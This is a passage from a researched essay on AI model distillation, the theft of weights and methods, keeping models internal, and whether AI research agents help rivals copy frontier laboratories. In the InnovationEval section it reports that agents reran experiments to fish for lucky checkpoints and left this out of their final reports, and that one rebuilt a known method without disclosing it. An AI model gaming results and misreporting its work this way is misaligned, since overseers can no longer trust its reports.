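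Many of those probabilities are too small to affect the training much, so the researchers evened them out with a setting called the temperature, *T*. If *z*ᵢ is the teacher's raw score for label *i*, then

probability of label *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose the teacher gives the picture raw scores of 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.7 percent, 0.2 percent and almost zero. At a temperature of 5, they are 70, 21 and 9 percent, and the student can easily learn that a BMW looks more like a truck than like a carrot.

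On a standard test of handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors and a smaller network made 146. When the researchers also trained the smaller network to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. At first it answered "3" too rarely, but after they corrected this bias it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise them from the probability of being a 3 that the teacher gave to other digits.

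### How a follower distils a language model

A rival with only a customer account usually can't use the original method of distillation, which trains one model to match the probabilities another assigns to every possible next word. The customer sees only the word the model picks. Repeating a request reveals little about unlikely words, since a word with a 1-in-1,000 chance would appear about once in 1,000 tries. The original method still works with open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can read its probabilities. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert writes that people now use "distillation" to mean training on synthetic data, which is text written by a model.

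The follower begins by choosing prompts that exercise the skills it wants. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a typical set has about a million prompts, and that finding good ones is now often the hardest part. The follower then collects the teacher's answers to these prompts, preferably with the reasoning behind them. The answer alone to a mathematics problem teaches a student little about how to solve the next one, and Lambert suspects this is why Google hid its Gemini models' reasoning from users. The follower discards bad answers and trains its own model to predict the remaining text one word at a time. Developers call this stage supervised fine-tuning.

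A follower can also use the teacher model to write practice tasks or grade the student model's work. Lambert doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models as graders on a large scale, because it would be expensive and the grades are not reliable enough to help much.

### How much the student learns

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. The table, from Epoch AI, compares them on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students; MATH, a set of mostly easier competition problems; and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

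| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME, although R1 is much larger than the table suggests. R1 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each word but has many more in total. The smallest student kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 percent of its score on AIME. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, it did only slightly better than guessing. An easy test can therefore make a small student look much closer to its teacher than it is.

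Unlike a rival, DeepSeek also owned the teacher model, R1, so it could collect as much of R1's reasoning as it wanted. The student models had already learned a great deal from Alibaba's training, so their scores don't reflect only what they learned from R1.

Epoch AI's guess that distillation could save a follower several times its compute rests partly on these results. Without distillation, a model would have needed several times as much pretraining compute to do as well on GPQA, and at least a hundred times as much to do as well on MATH. Epoch did not want to rely on individual tests, so it looked for broader comparisons. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models it distilled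 them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. The mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch isn't sure how these differences in text and model size translate into compute.

People disagree about whether a student can overtake its teacher. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Lambert thinks overtaking is unlikely but possible. Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was better for a time than the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to distillation from Opus. A follower can also learn from several teachers and then improve its model by other means.

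### What American companies and agencies allege

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges it reported in February to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, some of which led to particular researchers. The main targets were coding, the use of software tools and reasoning through long tasks. Anthropic also said that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

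OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a US House committee the same month, according to Just Security. In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had carried out the largest campaign yet. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* puts it at 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. All these counts come from Anthropic, and nobody else has verified them.

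If they are right, some of the companies collected enough text to make a difference. Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process. MiniMax and Moonshot would then have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, compared with about 20 billion in the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3. Lambert considered DeepSeek's share negligible. On the same assumption, it would be 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, close to the 4 billion that Epoch AI thinks is enough to distil R1. But many of DeepSeek's requests were for grading, so its exchanges may have been shorter and less useful.

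The American government went further in September 2026. In a joint advisory, its electronic intelligence, cybersecurity and law enforcement agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six companies of making distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence, because the amount of text a company collected doesn't show how much its models improved.

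The dates in the advisory also raise doubts. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. At least eight of the 12 came out after R1, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, after the period the agencies describe. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. But most of the listed models still came out too late to explain how the original R1 came so close to OpenAI's o1, which isn't on the list.

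### Replies from the companies and Beijing

The accused companies have said little. None of the three had responded to the February allegations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) also did not immediately answer questions about the September advisory.

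The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically in July that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

Moonshot certainly could not have built K3 from scratch in that time. But Fable 5 was returning to the market on 1 July. It must have been available in early June, because eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that its restriction began on 12 June. Supervised fine-tuning also comes late in training, so Moonshot could have added Fable 5's answers to a nearly finished model. Lambert still thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, given the timing.

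The Chinese government denied the accusations and called them hypocritical. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said that the United States had no evidence and that many American companies distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). At least one American company, the start-up Thinking Machines, had used Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (*Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). However, Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about fraud. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and uses it on its own models.

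Chinese commentators also point to original engineering. Science and Technology Daily's *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026) reports that changes to its architecture made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Moonshot could not have copied those changes from Claude's answers, because a model's answers don't reveal its architecture. This is good evidence that Moonshot did its own research, though it doesn't show how much distillation added.

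### What a follower still has to build

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher at the company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that distilled text mainly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the largest gains. In that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts. Another model's answers are a poor substitute, because they don't correct the mistakes this model makes. Lambert adds that generating the attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so distillation cannot remove the need for that compute.

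Some simple arithmetic shows why the preparation is useful anyway. A model learns from a problem only if it sometimes gets it right. If it has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt and makes *N* attempts, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, then with 64 attempts per problem it solves about 6 percent of such problems at least once and learns nothing from the rest. If distillation raises that chance to 10 percent, the model solves nearly all of them at least once.

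A follower without a teacher could let its model make many more attempts, train it on the few correct answers, and repeat. Millidge thinks this works but wastes compute. In the example, a correct answer takes an average of 1,000 attempts instead of 10. Distillation should therefore help most when followers are short of chips or are entering a subject where their model can do almost nothing. Lambert gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead.

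DeepSeek had already shown that a model could learn to reason without a teacher's examples. It trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, starting from its pretrained base model. This was less efficient, and Millidge calls the result "slightly wonky". This version may still have learned from other companies' models, if some of their output was in the base model's training text.

Followers could also get examples from people. American laboratories pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to find experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge says Chinese developers could do the same, but use models' answers instead because they are much cheaper. Interconnected, a technology blog whose author visited most of China's leading laboratories, reports, however, that China currently has no comparable data industry, and that one research team said the suppliers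 it had tried were poor. The author expects such an industry would grow quickly if laboratories needed it.

Interconnected also suggested that distillation appeals mainly to independent laboratories, because those inside large technology companies already have plenty of data. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, if true, counts against this, because Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies and Anthropic attributed more exchanges to it than to the other three together.

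Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers building open models have had trouble switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model sometimes gives better results. A follower that loses access to the leaders' best models may therefore be set back less than expected.

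### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is for the final training of V3, the model on which it built R1. After R1 appeared, many people took the figure as proof that DeepSeek had matched an expensive American model very cheaply. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek calculated the figure by pricing about 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour, and explicitly left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1. If experiments raised the cost of V3 by the same proportion that Cottier estimated for GPT-3, the total would be about $23 million.

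The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading for a different reason: it omits the "true cost" of distilled data. Buying that data may not have cost much. Anthropic charged $50 for a million tokens of Fable 5's output in July 2026, according to Fortune. At that price, the 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1 would cost $200,000. Even the 100 billion that Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained from Claude would cost $5 million.

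Buying a model's answers costs far less than the leader spent building the model. If DeepSeek did train on American models' answers, its reported costs might be accurate but still be a poor guide to what the same work would cost without a leader to learn from.

### What would happen without access

Chinese models have come closer to American ones since 2023, but *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, cautions that "convergence does not establish causation". The paper's approximate readings of the Epoch Capabilities Index illustrate why. The gap fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November, even though several Chinese companies were distilling heavily that year, by the agencies' account. It might have grown more if they hadn't been.

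Kimi K3 is equally hard to interpret. It scored 158 on the index, only 5 points below Fable 5, but British and American government testers found it significantly worse than other frontier models at hacking, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Such an uneven model could result from distillation aimed at a few skills, or from a developer's decision to train mainly on skills other than hacking.

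A better test would be to cut off access and see whether followers slow down. Kratsios has in effect predicted that they will, arguing in an April memo that distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation (quoted in Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects a ban to slow Chinese progress but not stop it, and Interconnected predicts a temporary setback for some laboratories.

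Suppose a follower is four months behind a leader and both advance 1 unit a month. If 0.4 of the follower's monthly unit comes from distillation and access suddenly ends, the follower will be 8.8 months behind after a year. If only 0.1 comes from distillation, it will be 5.2 months behind. A temporary setback would at first look much like the 0.4 case, but the lag would stop growing once the follower had found other data. Since a single release can change a measured lag by months, it might take more than a year to tell these cases apart.

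The American measures of November 2026 target smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad as well as distillation, so if Chinese developers fall behind, the loss of computing power could be the reason. Comparing companies and skills could help separate the two causes. If distillation was the core of their strategy, the companies that relied on it most should slow down most, especially in the coding and tool use that Anthropic says they targeted. A shortage of chips should slow progress more evenly across companies and skills.

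The test would also require followers to have really lost access to the leaders' models, and Lambert thinks stopping distillation completely is almost impossible while companies sell their models so widely. Even after losing access, followers could keep using the answers they had already collected, or switch to open-weight teachers. If they still kept pace, they would at least not have needed the leaders' newest models.

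### Models that nobody outside can query

A leader can stop rivals from distilling a model by not letting them use it. According to Lambert, frontier laboratories already keep some models private and use them to write training data for the models they sell. A rival can then distil only the models on sale, without seeing the private models' answers.

If the developer of the first AGI used it only internally, followers would have no answers from it to train on. They could still distil older models, but those would lack the AGI's new skills. If the developer sold access, a rival could start collecting answers on the first day, as MiniMax allegedly did with Claude. The rival would still need enough compute for its own reinforcement learning, and a base model large enough to learn from them. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad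 range of abilities.

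## Secrecy, theft and withheld models

A leader that keeps its AGI off the market stops rivals from training on its answers. They can still try to steal the weights, learn the method or hire the staff. The leader can guard its weights much more easily than its ideas.

### Weights, methods and know-how

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) called the weights an AI developer's "crown jewels". To run a model, a thief who has its weights needs only suitable machines and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. But a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most staff can do their jobs without being able to copy them. A developer can therefore keep them on a few closely watched machines with a slow connection to the outside world. At 1 megabyte a second, a 2-terabyte file would take 23 days to send, while ten pages of notes would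 take a fraction of a second.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's work to the techniques and design know-how that make AI better or cheaper. They found no strong connection between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Experts at their workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Some methods are also visible in the product. After OpenAI released o1, rivals knew that training models to reason at length was worthwhile.

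A thief who steals a method doesn't get a working model, but can use the method in every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient in a year. A follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute and is a year behind in algorithms would be at a 28-fold disadvantage, which it could reduce to tenfold by stealing all the leader's methods. If it stole the weights instead, it would have the leader's current model at once, but would still be at a large disadvantage in training the next one.

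The tacit knowledge of a large team is harder to steal, because nobody has all of it and no document contains it. Rivals get it by hiring its members. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop staff from joining a competitor. A company can forbid departing researchers to take documents, but they still remember what worked. Their knowledge goes out of date, however, so a rival has to keep hiring to stay informed. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, someone who left 16 months ago knows methods that need four times as much compute as the current ones.

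Much of the method for building AGI may already be public. Published research covers large-scale pretraining, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and software that lets a model use tools and store notes. Today's models still have trouble learning from experience and keeping to a plan over very long tasks, but researchers have publicly suggested several remedies for each. If AGI is some combination of these known parts, the leader's secret is which combination works, and a rival with enough compute could find it by experiment. As compute gets cheaper, more rivals could afford to try. Secrecy would protect the leader for longer if AGI needed an idea that nobody else had thought of, or if testing each combination required an enormous training run.

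### Security at the leading laboratories

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies, and defined five levels of protection for model weights, from level 1, which can keep out amateurs, to level 5, which could withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. In 2024 RAND found that companies had not fully adopted several urgent measures, such as giving fewer people access to the weights. Most of these measures would have taken about a year. At the time, nobody could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and RAND thought developing the necessary defences might take five years.

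Companies don't publish their security levels, so later estimates are partly guesswork. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker thought most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, which should stop organised criminals and disloyal employees. The speaker thought a few might have begun work on level 4. According to a newsletter post, *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a task force is trying to turn level 5 into a standard companies could adopt, while the laboratories' security teams want better protection that doesn't slow research.

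If these accounts are right, a determined state could probably steal a leading company's weights. Anthropic has accused companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill its models. This is weak evidence that those companies had not obtained its weights, because with the weights they could have generated as many answers as they liked on their own machines.

Protecting methods is more disruptive than protecting weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who thought that even unsophisticated adversaries could exploit careless or disloyal staff. The study's main recommendation is to divide up information so that few people know a whole method. At the two highest of its five security levels, researchers would work in isolated buildings, undergo government-style vetting and accept limits on travel and communication. These restrictions could slow the leader's research,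 since people who can't discuss their work may repeat what others have already done, as Kurchatov's colleagues did. A company may therefore protect its weights much more strictly than its methods.

### Known leaks and thefts

RAND's 2024 study reported that one leading model, or perhaps two, had already leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral AI model in 2024. Neither company had the best model in the world, so these leaks don't show what a rival would gain by obtaining it. Meta itself released the weights of later models.

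The best-documented theft of methods involved Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that prosecutors said Ding took chip designs and information about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. The thefts began in 2022, when a young Chinese company was trying to recruit him. According to Business Today (2026), Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, the following year, and prosecutors said its documents described plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform.

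In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against the conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

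The case shows that one employee could take thousands of pages of Google's secrets, but it doesn't show that a follower could do much with them. Ding took plans for computing infrastructure, and anyone using them would still have needed to make chips and build data centres. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Clumsy thieves are presumably more likely to end up in court than skilled ones, so the public cases probably understate what intelligence agencies can take.

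On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room. Prosecutors have charged one of the company's engineers, and officials say the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about its technology (ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026)). OpenAI believes the device had been there for about two days, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The charge is unproven, but whoever planted the recorder could have learned plans and methods without access to the model weights.

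### Keeping a model inside the company

Rivals can't query a model that its developer uses only internally, and they may not know what it can do. While DeepMind was holding back its Gopher paper, for example, other laboratories may not have known that somebody had improved on GPT-3. A developer can also reveal a model's abilities without giving anyone access. When OpenAI announced o3 months before releasing it, rivals learned that such abilities were possible but had none of the model's answers to train on.

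On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were already on sale, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic's withdrawal probably did little to slow rivals. It lasted only 19 days, and rivals had already seen what the models could do and could keep using any answers they had collected.

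A company could keep AGI to itself for longer, but it would lose revenue. Suppose Anthropic, which has sales of about $68 billion a year, kept its next model private, and a rival released an equally good one and took a fifth of Anthropic's sales. Anthropic would lose $13.6 billion a year. Given its spending commitments, it would struggle to go long without income from its best models. A government project wouldn't depend on customers in this way.

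Secrecy can also make recruiting harder. Bostrom observed that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation, and that this probably matters most to the most talented young researchers. Meta's hiring drive suggests that high pay can overcome this problem. High pay would help less if a project required government vetting, because many of the people it wanted might not pass.

Outsiders have less chance to notice that a withheld model is dangerous. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Clymer, Duan and colleagues pointed out that the British and American testing institutes examined models only before public release and had no way to track models used internally. They recommended that developers quickly tell their governments about any potentially catastrophic risks found in internal models. A developer can also invite outside testers, though every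 additional person who knows about a model could leak information about it.

### Whether secrecy buys time

Bostrom's main worry about openness is that it would bring rivals closer together just when the leader most needed to slow down. Suppose some essential safety work takes six months and can be completed only after the rest of the AI is finished. A leader that is a year ahead can do the work and still be first, but one that is three months ahead will be overtaken if a rival skips it. The more rivals are near the front, the more likely at least one is to skip it. By late 2026 the leading closed developers were so close together that none could have stopped for six months and expected to stay ahead.

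Openness would also affect which rivals could win. Bostrom expects that if everyone had the same algorithms, differences between projects would come mainly from compute and data. If nobody shared anything, each project would have to make every discovery itself, which would greatly favour the largest. A small group would have its best chance if nearly all the ideas were public, hardware was plentiful and only one insight was missing.

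Bostrom favours partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. This could restore some of the scrutiny lost to secrecy without giving rivals the source code, although safety researchers might need to know a lot about how the model works.

### Whether merging projects would make theft harder

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether combining the Western AGI projects into one, as some have proposed, would protect the model weights. A merged project would have fewer systems to secure and more money and government help to secure them. But it would be a more valuable target, and might attract stronger attacks before its defences were ready.

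Suppose three projects are equally advanced, and a foreign intelligence service has a 20 percent chance of stealing each one's weights. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49 percent. Merging the projects would cut this to 20 percent if nothing else changed. The merger would increase the risk of theft only if it provoked attacks with more than a 49 percent chance of success. The benefit would be smaller if all three projects had the same weakness, because a thief who could steal from one could then probably steal from all of them.

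Forethought couldn't tell which effect would be larger. It thought a merger would probably do more to protect the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has great resources and would have more reason to use those resources. It also noted that a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects did, and that the government could help several projects with security without merging them. It tentatively concluded that merging would be a mistake, mainly because it would give one project too much power.

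### Stopping rivals by force or law

A leader might try to keep its lead by preventing anyone else from finishing. A government with the first superintelligence might attack its rivals as soon as it could, like the power-seeking AI in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the prospect of such an attack would endanger the leader itself. States that believe the first superintelligence will leave them defenceless, even if they have nuclear weapons, have a strong reason to spy on the project or attack it before it succeeds. They might see a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres or chip factories as less risky than waiting.

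Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to avoid this danger. It might keep the project secret, its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible on the scale required. The satellite images of Huawei's data centre at Horinger support this view, though such images don't show what a developer is training or how well the training is going.

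Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a similar argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any state that tried to dominate its rivals with AI could expect them to sabotage its project, first by covert hacking and, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. The three writers call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

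Sabotage could shorten a lead or even erase it. But the attacker would have to know when to act, and if progress is steady, there might never be an obvious moment. The leader could restore its weights from a copy, keep its methods and staff, and retaliate against the attacker's data centres. The threat of sabotage is also less credible if AI advances gradually. Katzke and Futerman accept that other states could then keep up, so the first project would be less dangerous to them and they would have less reason to risk a war.

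Law gives a leader little protection against foreign rivals. The American government can take an American company's models off the market, as it did in June 2026, and restrict what chips China can buy, but it can't forbid a Chinese project. States could instead agree not to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could enforce such an agreement because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks doubtful, because companies already train commercial models in the kind of data centre a superintelligence project would use. Inspectors might have to examine the training itself, and they could then learn some of the methods the leader was trying to hide.

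## Whether automated research helps the copier or the leader

A rival that can't steal the leader's methods could use AI agents to work them out. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. Anyone can rent good agents, so if agents can turn a published hint into a working method within days, many more rivals will be able to copy the leader. In Gan's follower equation, agents would raise the rate of copying. But agents also help the leader invent, and the leader gets the best ones first, can keep them to itself and has more chips to run them on.

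Hanson's expectation of sharing fits the first effect, and Yudkowsky's expectation of a runaway leader fits the second. If only a few rivals can copy the project, the reason may be that the agents' work takes so much compute.

### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent a training method as good as a recent human one they have never seen. The human method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time, with no internet access. They had to think of ideas for post-training, write the code, run the experiments and beat a strong existing method.

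On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains from lucky reruns. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. A laboratory that relied on such agents would have to check all their work, which would reduce the benefit to both leaders and followers.

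While Epoch was finishing the study, two newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of SDPO, without saying so, and got the highest score. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Epoch also gave the paper's text to a third model, Fable 5. None of the three matched the original result, so even an agent that has been shown the method can have trouble making it work.

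This evidence all comes from one method in one paper, and SDPO may be unusually hard to find or build. The comparison also favors human researchers, because it includes a method they published after it had worked but leaves out researchers who spent as much and found nothing.

### A task with quicker feedback

Agents do much better when they can measure every small improvement. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. The agents started with a recipe that needed 3,290 training steps to reach a target, while the best human entry needed 2,600. They had no internet access, but they knew that a better recipe existed. The table shows how much of that gap four of the models closed in their best runs.

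| Model | After 24 hours | At the end | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |

Fable 5 had eight chips for 8.7 days on the speedrun, or about 1,700 hours of chip time. That is less than it had for InnovationEval, where it made no progress, so more compute doesn't explain why it did so much better on the speedrun. A more likely reason is that the speedrun rewards many small changes, and each experiment quickly returns a clear score.

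The speedrun also required less originality. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs, and all the winning ingredients resembled published ones. Nearly every model proposed them. The best models did better because they ran their experiments more carefully, for example by retesting a failed idea after the rest of the recipe had changed.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did about as well as Opus 5, so a follower with enough chips would have a competent research agent even if the American companies stopped selling theirs. But Fable 5 was well ahead of Kimi K3 even when both had run for the same amount of time. These results are the best of several noisy runs, so small differences between models mean little.

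### Research without a score

Much AI research has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two papers that other researchers had written but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model for tables of data can detect data unlike what it was trained on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for chips. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

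They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. But the agents had done all the engineering, needing help with only one software bug. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 11 colleagues beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' judgement was much worse. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas, but they tested these on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. In critical reviews of their own drafts, they identified many of the same problems as the human graders, but they responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much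 the same way when the researchers gave it one of the questions.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. No one knows how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended questions like these.

### Reproducing published results

Copying a published result also takes judgement, because papers leave out many details that a copier has to work out. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks for training agents to copy results. Each task hides one results figure from a well-known paper and gives the agent an hour and a seventh of an advanced chip to reproduce it. That is often too little for the full experiment, so the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the paper's claim.

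They then trained an agent called Faraday on 242 of these tasks. Faraday has 27 billion weights and started as one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. It directs OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5, which writes the code. Faraday scored higher than both GPT-5.5 alone and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60 percent of the other 68 tasks, which came from scientific uses of AI. Its average score was 8 percent higher than GPT-5.5's and 6 percent higher than Claude's.

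This suggests that a follower could cheaply train an agent to be better at copying. But the improvement was modest, and Faraday depended on a leader's model to write its code. Falck and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to grade the work, though human experts broadly agreed with GPT-5.5 in the cases where it preferred Faraday. Reproducing one figure from a famous paper in an hour is also much easier than rebuilding a frontier method that its inventor has kept secret.

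### Whether agents copy better than they invent

These studies differ in too many ways to show that agents can copy but not invent. Faraday's tasks took an hour and Kirgis and colleagues' took six days, with different models and graders. Faraday succeeded relative to other agents, whereas the papers fell short of the standard of a top conference. A fair comparison would give the same agent the same problem with and without help.

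Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, did this with older models. They took 19 successive improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun record, gave agents the code for the previous record and asked them to produce the next one. Some agents got no hint, while others got pseudocode, a description in words or a short paper about the change. The score was the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

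share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cut it to 9.5, the agent would have recovered 25 percent of the improvement. Without hints, the agents recovered less than 20 percent on average, and even with detailed hints they struggled to match the human records. The models were from the generation of DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

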